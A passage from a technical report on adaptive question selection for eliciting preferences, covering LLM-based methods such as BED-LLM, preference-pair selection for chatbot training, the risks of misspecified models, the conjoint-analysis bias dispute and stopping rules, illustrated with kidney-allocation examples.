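OPEN fixes its list of features before the first question. In BED-LLM, a method by Choudhury and colleagues, the language model proposes new hypotheses about the user during the conversation. The software must then determine how much weight to give the model's probabilities.

A system that chooses questions could use the language model to estimate either how a user who fits a given hypothesis about their preferences would answer, or which hypothesis is likely given an answer. Both approaches would give the same result if the model's probabilities were consistent, but language models' probabilities are not. Choudhury and colleagues use the first approach because a multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers, so the model's probabilities for them are easy to read off. Descriptions of someone's taste in films can take countless forms,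 and a language model's probabilities over them are a poor guide to its real uncertainty.

The researchers tested these choices on Twenty Questions, the guessing game from the earlier example. They used animals and things as well as celebrities, with 100 targets of each kind and six language models. On average, BED-LLM found the target 37 percentage points more often than the same model did when prompted to ask informative questions. The results for GPT-4o and celebrities show which parts mattered:

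| Version | Celebrities identified |
|---|---|
| Prompted to ask an informative question | 45% |
| Prompted to reason before asking | 63% |
| Full BED-LLM | 86% |
| Score ignores the noise in answers | 64% |
| Hypotheses not checked against earlier answers | 52% |
| Hypotheses predicted from answers instead of answers from hypotheses | 55% |
| Language model picks from the proposed questions, without a calculation | 50% |

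Each figure has a standard error of about four or five points, so the full method's lead is clear. Leaving out the check on hypotheses hurt performance as much as leaving out the calculation. Without the check, the model kept proposing people that earlier answers had ruled out, and the problem grew as the conversation got longer. Much of the gain therefore came from using the answers properly, as it did with CAPE.

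Choudhury and colleagues then tested film preferences with 200 simulated users, each given a paragraph describing their taste. Each user answered five multiple-choice questions and rated ten recommended films. Users rated BED-LLM's recommendations higher than the prompted model's, even when a different language model played the user. A version that ignored the noise in answers did no better than the prompted model, probably because people's tastes are less clear-cut than facts such as a celebrity's nationality.

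None of these comparisons included random questions or a fixed list, so they can't show how much adaptation saved. The guessing game is also unusually well suited to adaptation. Once the player knows that the celebrity was born in the twentieth century, asking about the nineteenth reveals nothing. In CAPE's setting, nearly every remaining question still reveals something.

### Choosing comparisons to train a language model

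Developers face a related choice when they decide which pairs of chatbot responses to label as training data. Two studies from 2026 tested adaptive selection of these pairs, both with AI judges instead of people.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained models on judgments of the models' own responses. Their adaptive method picked the prompts with the most uncertain responses, then the pairs with the largest estimated gap in quality. It mostly tied with random selection or lost to it. With GPT-5 as the judge, the model trained on random pairs beat its starting version 54.7% of the time, while the model trained on adaptively selected pairs did so 49.0% of the time. Each adaptive cycle also took 20 times as long as a random one. The adaptive method was most useful for a small model that sometimes lost general ability in training, because it largely prevented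 that loss.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) drew responses from 30 models. Training on random pairs of these responses raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.046. Pairs chosen by three existing adaptive methods raised it by only 0.016 to 0.023, but pairs chosen by two new adaptive methods raised it by 0.120 and 0.127.

One of the three weaker methods looked for the most uncertain comparisons. The other two looked for the best responses, so they often paired two good ones. The new methods pair a response that looks good with one that looks bad. A preference survey would skip such a pair because the winner is easy to predict, but the pair gives a chatbot in training a clear example of what to do and what to avoid.

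Melikidze and colleagues also trained models to predict preferences, a goal much closer to elicitation. On this task, selecting uncertain comparisons worked about as well as selecting at random, and the two new methods still did best.

A large gap in quality is not enough on its own, because the method Oh and colleagues tested also favoured large gaps. But its candidates all came from the model being trained, so they may have differed less than responses from 30 models.

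## What happens when the response model is wrong

An adaptive method uses its response model both to choose questions and to interpret the answers. If the model is wrong, the method may therefore ask the wrong questions and draw the wrong conclusions from the answers. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) calls this a "double impact". With random selection or a hand-picked list, the model affects only the conclusions.

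The response model is almost certainly wrong in some way. A researcher may leave out a feature the respondent cares about, assume an effect is linear when it actually levels off, or misjudge how noisy the answers are.

### A straight line through a curved preference

Suppose a respondent rates patients of different ages from 0 (lowest priority for a kidney) to 1 (highest). Let *x* stand for age, with −1 for a 20-year-old, 0 for a 50-year-old and 1 for an 80-year-old. She favours the young because they have the most years to gain and the old because they can't wait long, so her rating is *x*². The software models her rating as a straight line, *a* + *bx*. For simplicity, her answers contain no noise.

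The software will ask only about 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds, because under a straight-line model the variance of the predicted rating is a U-shaped function of *x* and is always highest at one of the two ends. This would be an excellent choice if her ratings did follow a line. The precision of the estimated slope depends on the sum of *x*² over the questions, which is three times as large at the ends as for evenly spread ages, so the software would need only a third as many questions to measure the slope equally well.

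But this respondent gives a rating of 1 at both ends, so the fitted line is *y* = 1. The model predicts top priority for everyone, including the 50-year-olds she would rate 0. If patients of every age are equally common in the target distribution, the mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}(1-x^2)^2\,dx = 1-\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{5} = \frac{8}{15}$$

Evenly spread questions lead to a different line. Her average rating is 1/3 and there is no overall slope, so the fitted line is *y* = 1/3, with an error of

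$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\left(\frac{1}{3}-x^2\right)^2 dx = \frac{1}{5}-\frac{1}{9} = \frac{4}{45}$$

This error is six times smaller. Taking the square roots of the two errors puts them on her rating scale, where a typical prediction is off by 0.73 with the end-point questions and by 0.30 with the evenly spread ones. Both lines are flat, which wrongly implies that age doesn't matter to her. The line from the evenly spread questions gets only her average rating right, but no straight line can predict her ratings better.

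The end-point questions would have done no harm if the software had assumed the right kind of curve, *y* = *βx*². A rating of 1 at either end gives *β* = 1, and the model then predicts every age correctly:

| Assumed model | Error with evenly spread questions | Error with end-point questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right curve, *βx*² | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line, *a* + *bx* | 4/45 | 8/15 |

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a similar comparison, in which the biased sample covers only part of the age range. A model with the right structure can fill in the missing ages, but one with the wrong structure fills them in incorrectly.

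In this example the software would choose the two ends whatever the respondent said, so a researcher could compute the same list in advance and get the same bad result. The problem comes from using a wrong model to choose the questions, so a fixed set built by optimal design is also at risk. Sloman and colleagues cite work from as early as 1959 on this weakness of optimal fixed designs.

With yes-or-no choices, the most informative question usually depends on earlier answers. If the response model is wrong, a misread answer can shift the estimate and so change the next question. Errors in the estimate and in the choice of questions can then reinforce each other.

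### Splitting the error into three parts

Tang and colleagues separate the effect of a wrong model from the effect of badly placed questions. Write *f*\* for the respondent's true ratings, *f̄* for the best predictions the model could make for the target distribution, and *f̂* for the predictions it makes after the survey. The expected squared error over the target distribution is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-f^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f)\big]$$

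The first term, misspecification bias, measures how far even the best version of the model is from the respondent, and no choice of questions can reduce it. The second, estimation bias, is the distance between that best version and the one estimated from the survey. The third is a cross term, which is positive when the two errors tend to point the same way and negative when they partly cancel.

In the age example, the best line is *y* = 1/3 and the end-point questions lead to *y* = 1. The misspecification bias is 4/45, the estimation bias is (1 − 1/3)² = 4/9, and the cross term is zero:

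$$\frac{4}{45}+\frac{4}{9}+0=\frac{8}{15}$$

Five-sixths of the error therefore comes from which ages the software asked about. The cross term disappears because the fitted line is 2/3 above the best line at every age, and the best line's own errors, too high in the middle and too low at the ends, average to zero. A similar cancellation happens in any ordinary linear regression, but not in most other models.

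A single choice question shows how the cross term works. Suppose a respondent would pick patient A 70% of the time, but the best version of the model predicts 60%. If the survey leads to a prediction of 65%, its estimation error partly corrects the model's own error:

$$0.10^2+0.05^2-2(0.10)(0.05)=0.0025$$

If the survey leads to a prediction of 55%, the two errors add up and the squared error is 0.0225, nine times as large, even though the estimation error is five percentage points in both cases.

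This term may explain an odd result in one of Tang and colleagues' simulations, which used a misspecified model to locate hidden signal sources. As standard adaptive selection took more measurements, its data became more like the test cases, but its predictions got slightly worse. They suspect that the new measurements pushed the estimates in the same direction as the model's existing error, and they propose a selection score that accounts for this.

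Their paper also gives an upper limit on the error, which grows with the largest mismatch between the survey and the target distribution. If one kind of patient makes up 20% of a waiting list but only 2% of the survey questions, the mismatch is at least 10, and the guarantee is at least ten times weaker than with a perfect match. In the age example, the survey has no questions about most ages, so there is no guarantee. Nobody yet knows how close the limit is to the errors in practice.

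### Small surveys may not show the damage

The age example is extreme because the respondent's preference curves sharply and her answers contain no noise. With a milder curve and noisy answers, questions at the two ends can still be better in a short survey.

Suppose another respondent's ratings follow *x* + 0.2*x*², which rises from −0.8 to 1.2 with only a slight bend. Each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, half the range of her ratings. The software again fits a straight line. The curve adds 0.04 × 8/15 = 0.021 to the mean squared error with end-point questions and 0.04 × 4/45 = 0.004 with evenly spread ones. Noise adds about 4/(3*n*) and 2/*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. Adding the two parts gives the total error:

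| Number of questions | Error with end-point questions | Error with evenly spread questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.104 |
| 40 | 0.055 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| No limit | 0.021 | 0.004 |

With up to about 37 questions, the end-point questions are better because they reduce the effect of noise faster. Beyond that, the evenly spread questions are better, and their relative advantage keeps growing. Extra questions at the ends reduce the estimated uncertainty in the fitted line, but they can't remove the error caused by the bend.

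Adaptive methods did reasonably well in the trials with human respondents, even though none of the models can have been exactly right. One possible reason is that most of those questionnaires had only about 20 questions. A slightly wrong model may do little harm over 20 questions but much more over the 300 to 600 in some of the kidney studies. The trials did not measure how wrong their models were, so this explanation is untested.

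### Simulated surveys with a wrong model

Sloman and colleagues tested how often a wrong model makes adaptive selection worse than random selection. They first simulated 1,000 experiments in which the true relationship was quadratic, with different coefficients each time. The software fitted a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic curve to 100 observations, choosing these either adaptively or at random from the target distribution. They then scored the software's predictions by how much probability it had given to the outcomes of new cases.

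With the quadratic and cubic models, adaptive selection improved the predictions faster than random selection, but both methods ended up at the same accuracy. With the straight line, which left out a necessary term, adaptive selection led to worse predictions than random selection. The cubic model had an unnecessary term but still did well, because that term could be set to zero.

The researchers call the lasting disadvantage active learning bias. They measure it as the percentage by which the final prediction loss exceeds the loss of the best version of the model. The bias was larger when the straight line described the truth less well. They found the same pattern when they fitted a quadratic to data from a cubic curve.

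An unbalanced set of questions did more harm when the model was further from the truth. The researchers had expected a worse model to do more damage by choosing worse questions, but in these regressions the questions don't depend on the answers, so the software chose them in the same way however wrong its model was. Restricting the questions in other ways, such as leaving out part of the range, had a similar effect, so a hand-picked fixed set that omits an important group of cases could cause the same problem.

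### Respondents who dislike losses

A second simulation comes closer to preference elicitation. Artificial respondents could accept or refuse 200 gambles, each with one possible gain and one possible loss. The software assumed expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice under risk, with a single unknown parameter *α*. For a gamble that pays *G* with probability *p* and otherwise loses *L*, its value is

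$$V = pG^{\alpha}-(1-p)L^{\alpha}$$

The higher this value, the more likely the respondent is to accept. When the artificial respondents followed this model, adaptive and random selection eventually predicted their choices about equally well, but adaptive selection reached that accuracy faster.

In the main test, the respondents instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which generally describes human choices better. They distorted probabilities and gave losses between one and two times as much weight as gains. The researchers chose settings that produced behavior no value of *α* could reproduce. Over 100 questions and 1,000 simulated experiments, adaptive selection led to systematically worse predictions than random selection.

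Adjusting *α* can't make up for the missing features. For example, if a gamble offers an even chance of winning or losing 10, the gain and the loss cancel out under the software's model, so it predicts a 50% chance of acceptance whatever the value of *α*. A respondent who counts losses double, treats probabilities correctly and has an *α* of 0.5 would accept the gamble only 17% of the time.

The software can also misinterpret such a respondent's answers. If the possible gain rises to 20, the same person still refuses 72% of the time. The software's model can't predict a refusal rate above 50% for this gamble, and it gets closest by setting *α* to zero, which means the size of the gain or loss makes no difference. The resulting estimate would suggest that someone who strongly dislikes losses is indifferent to the amounts. In a health or financial setting, someone might act on that estimate,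 so the harm could go beyond poor predictions.

The human trial by Toubia and colleagues avoided this mistake because its model of risk had separate parameters for losses and distorted probabilities. The model could still have been wrong in other ways.

Sloman and colleagues also tested yes-or-no answers generated by a quadratic logistic model, using software that assumed a linear one. Adaptive selection again did worse than random selection. They deliberately picked cases with a lot of misspecification, so the result shows the problem can occur with choice data, but not how common it is.

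All of these simulations also gave random selection an advantage by drawing its questions from the same distribution as the test cases, which made them representative. Random selection rarely has that advantage in a real survey. If the survey's question pool differs from the target distribution, random selection will be unrepresentative too, although it will still cover the whole pool.

### Assuming more noise

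The bias disappeared from Sloman and colleagues' regressions when they set the assumed standard deviation of the noise to 1,000 instead of its true value of 100. Adaptive and random selection then had almost the same prediction loss, even though the model still had the wrong shape.

The extra noise could have reduced the bias by leading the software to choose safer questions or by making the analysis less sensitive to the software's choices. To find out which, the researchers kept the questions chosen under the lower noise level and changed only the analysis. The bias shrank by nearly the same amount, so almost all of the reduction came from the analysis.

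This protection is limited. The prediction loss penalises a squared error in proportion to 1/*σ*², where *σ* is roughly the standard deviation of the model's predictions. Raising *σ* tenfold cuts the penalty for the same error to about a hundredth. In the age example, the fitted line would stay at *y* = 1 however much noise the software assumed, unless a strong prior moved it. The mean squared error would still be 8/15, but the wrong predictions would have a larger standard deviation.

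Assuming more noise in the response model can be useful if someone acts on the uncertainty. For example, a kidney programme might refer uncertain cases to a committee. If the programme always follows the model's best guess, assuming more noise may not change its decisions.

In the gambling simulation, the bias also shrank when the software assumed that respondents were only a tenth as sensitive to differences in value as they really were. Assuming a lower sensitivity keeps predicted probabilities closer to 50%, which limits the penalty for confident mistakes, and makes the posterior update more slowly. Imai and Camerer did the opposite in their trial on patience, so they had little protection if their model was wrong.

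Assuming more noise also reduces the number of questions that adaptation saves. In the earlier example with three rules, one answer raised the probability of rule A to 90%. Software that assumes a flip rate of 30% instead of 10% needs three such answers to get above 90%.

Sloman and colleagues suggest testing the model for misspecification or using a more flexible one. The cubic model's good performance supports the second option. But a more flexible model usually needs more answers, and its parameters can be harder to interpret. A hospital that wants to explain how much weight its surgeons give to waiting time may find a single number more useful than a flexible curve.

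### A dispute about adaptive questions in marketing

Adaptive selection can also create a bias even when the response model is right. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) found this in adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA), the commercial product that Netzer and Srinivasan later tested. ACA shows respondents two products that seem about equally attractive and asks how strongly they prefer one to the other.

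The bias arises because errors in earlier answers influence later questions. Suppose a respondent values a handle at 6 and a logo at 4. The software first asks how much more she values the handle. The true answer is 2, but her answer is equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low. The software then asks about whichever feature seems worth less, since that question looks closer to a tie. She answers the second question without error.

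| Error in the first answer | First answer | Second question | Estimate for the handle | Estimate for the logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 6 | Logo, answer 4 | 10 | 4 |
| −4 | −2 | Handle, answer 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Average | | | 8 | 6 |

The estimates are too high by 2 on average, which is a third of the handle's value and half of the logo's. In each case, the software measures one feature directly and infers the other from the first answer. The inferred feature is always the one the error has made look more valuable.

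Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 respondents who each answered 20 ACA questions about a laptop bag. The estimated value was 18% too high for the least important feature and 12% too high for the most important. Because price was one of the less important features, its inflated estimate made the others look less valuable in dollars. For example, a waterproof base worth $150 to buyers might appear to be worth only $142, so a company that could add it for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

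Keeping the adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA) questions but drawing new random errors for the answers made the bias statistically insignificant. This is the expected result if the bias comes from the link between past errors and later questions.

In real answers from 168 people, the estimated feature values were 42% higher on average among the 80 who had answered adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA) questions than among the 88 who had answered a balanced fixed set. This gap is much larger than the 12% to 18% bias in the paper's simulations, and random differences between the groups could account for some of it.

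### The reply from the likelihood principle

Liu, Otter and Allenby replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* (2007) that an analyst can ignore this bias once the data are in. Their argument rests on the likelihood principle, which holds that everything the data reveal about the parameters is in the likelihood, the probability of the observed answers under each possible set of parameters. For two questions, the probability of the whole survey is

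$$p(y_1, x_2, y_2 \mid \beta) = p(y_1 \mid x_1, \beta)\; p(x_2 \mid x_1, y_1)\; p(y_2 \mid x_2, \beta)$$

When software picks the second question after seeing the first answer, the likelihood includes the probability of that choice. This probability equals 1 if the software follows a strict rule, and given the first answer, it doesn't depend on the respondent's preferences. A Bayesian analysis therefore gives the same posterior as if the researcher had chosen both questions in advance.

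Liu and colleagues' own simulation shows the bias, in a conference paper published in the proceedings of Sawtooth Software (2008), the company behind ACA. The simulation has three questions. The first two measure two features directly. The third asks about their difference if the first two answers have the same sign and about their sum if they don't, so that the expected answer is close to zero. The true values are 1 and 2, but the ordinary least-squares estimates average 1.198 and 2.406, about 20% too high.

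Hauser and Toubia start with a respondent whose preferences are known and average the error in her estimates over many repeated surveys, whereas a Bayesian starts with the answers and averages over the respondents who could have given them. In the handle example, a first answer of 6 and a logo value of 4 could come from someone who values the handle at 6 and made an error of +4, or from someone who values it at 14 and made an error of −4. If the two kinds of respondent are equally common, the estimate of 10 is correct on average for people who give those answers. If high values are rarer, a suitable prior will lower the estimate.

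The argument also holds only if the analyst keeps all the data that influenced the choice of questions. ACA uses people's initial ratings of the features to choose its first comparisons. If the analyst discards these ratings, the selection rule no longer cancels out. Hauser and Toubia found that hierarchical Bayes, which pools information across respondents, did not remove the biases in their simulations. But when they used it to estimate the error in the real answers, they included only the paired comparisons, so this analysis did not meet Liu and colleagues' condition.

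A company choosing a survey method can avoid much of the dispute with an adaptive method that asks people to choose a product instead of rating the strength of their preference. Hauser and Toubia found no sign of the bias in such a method. In their simulations, ACA's close comparisons were also about 26.5% less efficient than a balanced fixed set. A close comparison carries no extra information in a linear model with numerical answers, though it does in the Bradley-Terry model.

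### Why a wrong model makes the selection rule matter

The likelihood argument is sound if the response model is correct. In the age example, the software's selection rule also drops out of the likelihood, because it depends only on the model and the earlier questions. A Bayesian who assumes a straight line and a weak prior will conclude that *y* = 1 after enough end-point questions, but that *y* = 1/3 if the questions are evenly spread. Both analyses follow the likelihood principle, but one has six times the error of the other.

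With the right curve, both sets of questions would lead to *β* = 1, so the analyst could safely ignore how the software chose them. A wrong model has no true parameters, only a best approximation for a particular mix of cases, and the selection rule determines that mix. Liu and colleagues describe the likelihood as the analyst's view of how the answers arise. Their proof that adaptive selection adds no further complication assumes that this view is right.

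The real laptop-bag data may contain this problem. Earlier critics of ACA had suggested that people use more of the rating scale than they should when two products are nearly equal. A respondent who slightly prefers one bag might move the slider a long way because the scale allows it. ACA's model assumes that the answer equals the true difference plus random noise, so it would treat the exaggeration as a real preference. ACA also uses many close comparisons, where the exaggeration would be greatest. This could explain part of the 42% gap, and the likelihood argument would not rule out the resulting error.

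An analyst who doubts the model can give more weight to answers about cases the survey has under-represented. Suppose patients aged 20, 50 and 80 are equally common on the waiting list, but 40% of the questions are about 20-year-olds, 20% about 50-year-olds and 40% about 80-year-olds. The respondent from the age example rates the youngest and oldest patients at 1 and the 50-year-olds at 0, so the fitted line is *y* = 0.8. The best line for this waiting list is *y* = 2/3. The analyst can recover it by weighting each answer by that age's share of the waiting list divided by its share of the questions. The weights are 1.67 for the 50-year-olds and 0.83 for the others.

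These weights depend on how often the software asked about each age, which an analyst can ignore under the likelihood principle. They also make the estimate noisier, because a few answers count for more. If the software has asked only about 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds, no weights can help, because there are no answers about 50-year-olds to weight more heavily.

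## Regions the model wrongly believes it understands

An adaptive method rarely asks about a case when every set of preferences it considers gives the same prediction. If that prediction is wrong, the answers the method collects will not reveal the mistake. In the three-rule kidney example, all three rules favoured the same patient in the easy pair, so asking about that pair had an expected information gain of zero.

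Suppose the profiles also show how much each patient drinks, which none of the rules takes into account. The respondent follows rule A and looks only at life years, except that she never chooses a heavy drinker over a patient who drinks little. In the easy pair, the patient who is better on all three features drinks heavily. In the other pairs, both patients drink little.

### A pair the software never asks about

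The software starts with a life-years pair and keeps asking others like it, because every answer fits rule A:

| Life-years answers so far | Probability of rule A | Score of another life-years pair (bits) | Score of the easy pair (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.531 | 0 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.211 | 0 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.030 | 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.0035 | 0 |

The easy pair's score stays at exactly zero, while the life-years score shrinks with each answer but never reaches zero. The software could therefore ask a thousand more life-years questions without asking about the easy pair.

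Suppose one in ten comparisons on the real waiting list is between a heavy drinker with more life years to gain and a light drinker with fewer. The software will pick the wrong patient in all of them, no matter how many questions the respondent answers.

The same thing can happen with weights instead of rules. Under both sets of weights in the report's first kidney example, the heavy drinker leads by 2.8 units of utility and has a 94% chance of being chosen. The two sets give different predictions for many other pairs, but the same prediction for this one, so the score is again zero.

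A fixed set that contained the pair would expose the error, though one answer would not be enough. Every rule gives a 10% chance of refusing the heavy drinker, so a single refusal looks like a randomly flipped answer. If the set had three such pairs and she refused all three heavy drinkers, the model would assign that result a probability of only 0.1%.

Even then, the three refusals would leave the probabilities of the rules unchanged, because they are equally unlikely under every rule. A researcher would find the error only by comparing the predicted answers with the real ones and noticing what the surprising cases have in common. Researchers who remove questions with an obvious answer at the design stage would probably delete this pair, since the heavy drinker is ahead on every feature they expected to matter.

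Software that estimates both the flip rate and the rule would give the easy pair a positive score, because a surprising answer would suggest a careless respondent. The software would therefore ask the question, but it would then attribute her refusals to carelessness. If the designer counted only information about the rules, the score would fall back to roughly zero.

### Errors last where the questions stop

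Adaptive selection can also lock in an error when the model does contain a better answer. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, gives an example that works equally well with patients. Suppose the software wants to know who should get priority, and looks for a single waiting time above which the respondent says yes. Her answers don't follow any cut-off perfectly:

| Waiting time | Share of patients | Respondent's answer | Cut-off the software settles on | Best cut-off |
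|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 45% | No | Correct | Correct |
| Fairly short | 5% | Yes | Wrong | Correct |
| Fairly long | 5% | No for the shorter half, yes for the longer half | Correct | Half wrong |
| Long | 45% | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| Total error | | | 5% | 2.5% |

The survey begins with a few random questions. Since 90% of patients are in the two large groups, five random questions will all come from those groups 59% of the time. When that happens, the software puts its cut-off about halfway between them, among the patients with fairly long waits. Every later question is about that group, because its patients are closest to the cut-off. The software never learns that the respondent would say yes to patients with fairly short waits, so its error stays at twice the achievable level no matter how many answers it collects.

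The software can avoid this mistake by keeping every cut-off that is still plausible. After the random questions, the right cut-off could be anywhere between the two large groups. Some of these cut-offs give priority to patients with fairly short waits and others don't, so asking about those patients would help rule some out. A posterior also keeps track of the plausible cut-offs. One of the two adaptive methods that Keswani and colleagues tested keeps only a single boundary, so it can make this mistake.

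Keeping all the possibilities doesn't help with the heavy drinker, because the three rules agree about him. Dasgupta describes an algorithm that allows for imperfect rules and is guaranteed to approach the best one available. When the remaining rules agree on a case, the algorithm fills in their answer without asking the respondent. That answer always matches the best rule's, but it may differ from the one the respondent would have given. In the kidney survey, the algorithm would record that she had chosen the heavy drinker.

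An imperfect model also limits how many questions adaptation can save. If some cut-off fits every answer, the software can find it by repeatedly halving the range, and about 20 questions locate it as precisely as a million random ones would. If even the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, there are situations where no adaptive method can get very close to that rule's accuracy with much less than a tenth of the questions that random selection needs.

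*D-CALM* (2023), a paper on choosing training examples, warns that a system picking cases by its own uncertainty can become "confidently wrong" about the rest. The risk grows when it picks many cases at once, because they may all come from the same uncertain region. A survey that chooses ten questions at a time could have this problem. The paper's method sorts the cases into clusters and chooses informative ones from each to try to avoid it.

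### The hot stove effect

People who learn from experience can make a similar mistake. Someone who has a bad first meal at a restaurant may never go back and never learn that the kitchen was having an off day. Someone whose first meal was unusually good will return and correct the impression. People therefore tend to underestimate the things they try, a bias researchers call the hot stove effect.

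In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) proves that the bias remains even if a bad start only makes people try something less often. In his example, payoffs have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative.

If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more trials are expected to pull the overall average down to 1/6. If they average −1, one more trial is expected to bring it up only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the errors don't cancel. With *k* first trials, *h* more after a good start, *l* more after a bad one and a standard deviation of *σ*, the average error is

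$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

For the numbers above, this comes to −0.141, and 59% of learners have a negative average. The error has the same sign for any payoff distribution, as long as better starts always lead to more trials.

A preference survey would be biased if it asked more questions about features that seemed important at first. Suppose a researcher asks two questions about dependents, then ten more if the answers suggest that dependents matter and one more if they don't. If the researcher simply averages all the answers, dependents will on average seem less important than they are.

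The comparison with adaptive selection fails in several ways. People avoid options that look bad, so their errors are biased in one direction. Adaptive selection asks about whatever the model is uncertain about, which usually includes features it has few answers about, so it returns to them. The easy pair is an exception because its score was zero from the start. The software got that pair wrong because of its assumptions, whereas Denrell's learner is misled by an unlucky sample.

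More data also affects the two errors differently. In Denrell's example, every option gets at least one more trial, and the bias fades as trials accumulate. The software never asks about the easy pair, so its error stays the same. The original hot stove effect, in which people avoid something altogether after a bad experience, is closer to the software's error.

A Bayesian learner avoids part of the problem. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' beliefs average out to the mean of their prior, even when early results determine how many trials they make. Most of the learners still end up below that mean. In his simulations, 53% did when individual payoffs had the same variance as the true averages, and 58% did when payoffs had five times that variance. Learners below the mean are less sure of their estimates than those above it, because they have made fewer trials.

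That proof assumes the learner's model is correct, as Liu and colleagues' likelihood argument did in the dispute over marketing surveys. The kidney software is also Bayesian, but its model is wrong, and its confidence about the heavy drinker is as high as its assumed flip rate allows.

### Deciding when to stop

A stopping rule ends the survey when more questions no longer seem worth asking. The simplest rule sets a fixed number of questions and needs no model. A precision rule ends the survey once the estimates of the respondent's preferences are close enough, for example when the posterior standard deviation of a parameter falls below a set value. A score rule ends it when even the best remaining question would add little.

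Precision and score rules both shorten the survey when the model is good, but the software evaluates them using the same posterior it uses to choose questions. In the kidney example, a score rule with a threshold of 0.01 bits and a precision rule requiring 99% certainty about the respondent's rule would both end the survey after three answers, without asking about drinking.

Xu and colleagues compared a score rule with a precision rule in their October 2026 preprint on VISTA. Their system describes each person's values with 32 numbers, each with its own uncertainty. It learned how these numbers relate to survey answers from 3,956 World Values Survey participants in the United States and Britain. It stops when the best remaining score is small compared with that person's best score at the start.

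The precision rule belonged to a computerised adaptive test, a standard type of adaptive questionnaire. This test describes each person with a single trait, *θ*, and predicts the answer to statement *j* by

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

Here *b*ⱼ is the trait level at which a person is equally likely to agree or disagree, and *a*ⱼ measures how sharply the answer depends on the trait. The test selects the statement expected to reveal the most about *θ* and stops when the standard error of *θ* falls below 0.30, a common textbook threshold. If *θ* has a standard deviation of 1 across people, this corresponds to a reliability of 1 − 0.30² = 0.91.

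The researchers ran both systems on the records of 848 other people. Each system could ask up to ten of the roughly 131 questions available per person, and used the answers it had collected to predict eight others. The results measure how much of the accuracy gain from knowing a person's full set of answers each system achieved.

VISTA achieved 44% of the gain after one question and 70% after two. It stopped after 8.1 questions on average, about 6% of the questionnaire, with 94% of the gain. Continuing to ten questions added 0.32 percentage points of accuracy, which could be due to chance. The one-trait test met its own precision rule after 6.7 questions but achieved only 31% of the gain.

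Stopping later would not have brought the one-trait test close to VISTA. In the paper's appendix, the test's share of the gain is 34%, 29%, 22% and 35% after one, two, five and ten questions. The main text gives somewhat higher figures, but the best result across five thresholds is still only 42%.

These percentages make the difference look bigger than it would be in practice. VISTA's lead over the one-trait test at its best threshold was 1.65 percentage points of accuracy. If both percentages are shares of the same full gain, as they seem to be, that gain was only about three percentage points. Most people's answers to many of these questions are easy to guess without knowing anything about the people themselves.

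### Precise about one trait

One likely explanation for the gap is that a single trait can't describe someone's values. The survey covers 15 topics, including religion, economics, immigration and trust. Two people with the same overall score might disagree about most of them, and the one-trait model can't represent this. Its standard error measures how precisely it has estimated the trait, not how well the trait predicts the person's other answers. The flat results fit this explanation, since more answers would make the estimate of *θ* more precise without improving the predictions.

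This is an interpretation, because the two systems differed in more than the number of traits. Each chose its own questions, used its own stopping rule and made its own predictions, and VISTA's larger model may simply predict better. The paper describes no adaptive baseline with several traits, which would have helped separate these explanations.

The researchers also tested both systems on PrimeX, a survey of Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, and on Food2D, a set of simulated users whose food tastes depend on spiciness and vegetarian content:

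| Data | VISTA's questions | VISTA's share of the gain | One-trait test's questions | One-trait test's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 8.1 of 131 | 94% | 6.7 of 131 | 31% |
| PrimeX | 8.4 of 33 | 63% | 9.6 to 10 of 33 | 58% |
| Food2D | 14.7 of 20 | 96% of its own final gain | 10.0 of 20 | 93% of its own final gain |

On PrimeX, the one-trait test's typical standard error never fell below 0.61, so its precision rule never took effect and it used almost all of its ten questions. A one-trait test therefore does not always stop too early. The difference between the two results was not statistically significant.

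On Food2D, the precision rule worked as intended. It stopped sooner than VISTA's rule, when the one-trait test was already close to its maximum accuracy. But after 20 comparisons, the test had achieved only 74% of the gain available to a method that knew each user's true tastes, compared with 91% for VISTA. The precision rule could detect when more comparisons would add little within the one-trait model, but not what that model left out.

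VISTA's rule has the same limitation in principle. Its one safeguard was that Xu and colleagues set its threshold using a separate group of respondents. This ties the rule to real answers only on average, so a person with an unusual combination of values could still get a short questionnaire and poor predictions. The researchers suggest measuring how well someone's answers fit the patterns in the population and asking more questions when the fit is poor, but they have not yet tested this.

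### When the uncertainty is badly estimated

So far the software has calculated its uncertainty correctly for its model. With a large model it usually has to approximate the posterior, and a poor approximation can miss uncertainty that the exact posterior would include. Suppose the kidney software represents the three rules by drawing five samples from the prior. There is a 24% chance that none of the samples follows rule C. If so, a pair that separates rule C from the other two will score zero instead of 0.412 bits, even though the model allows for rule C. With 100 samples, this would almost never happen.

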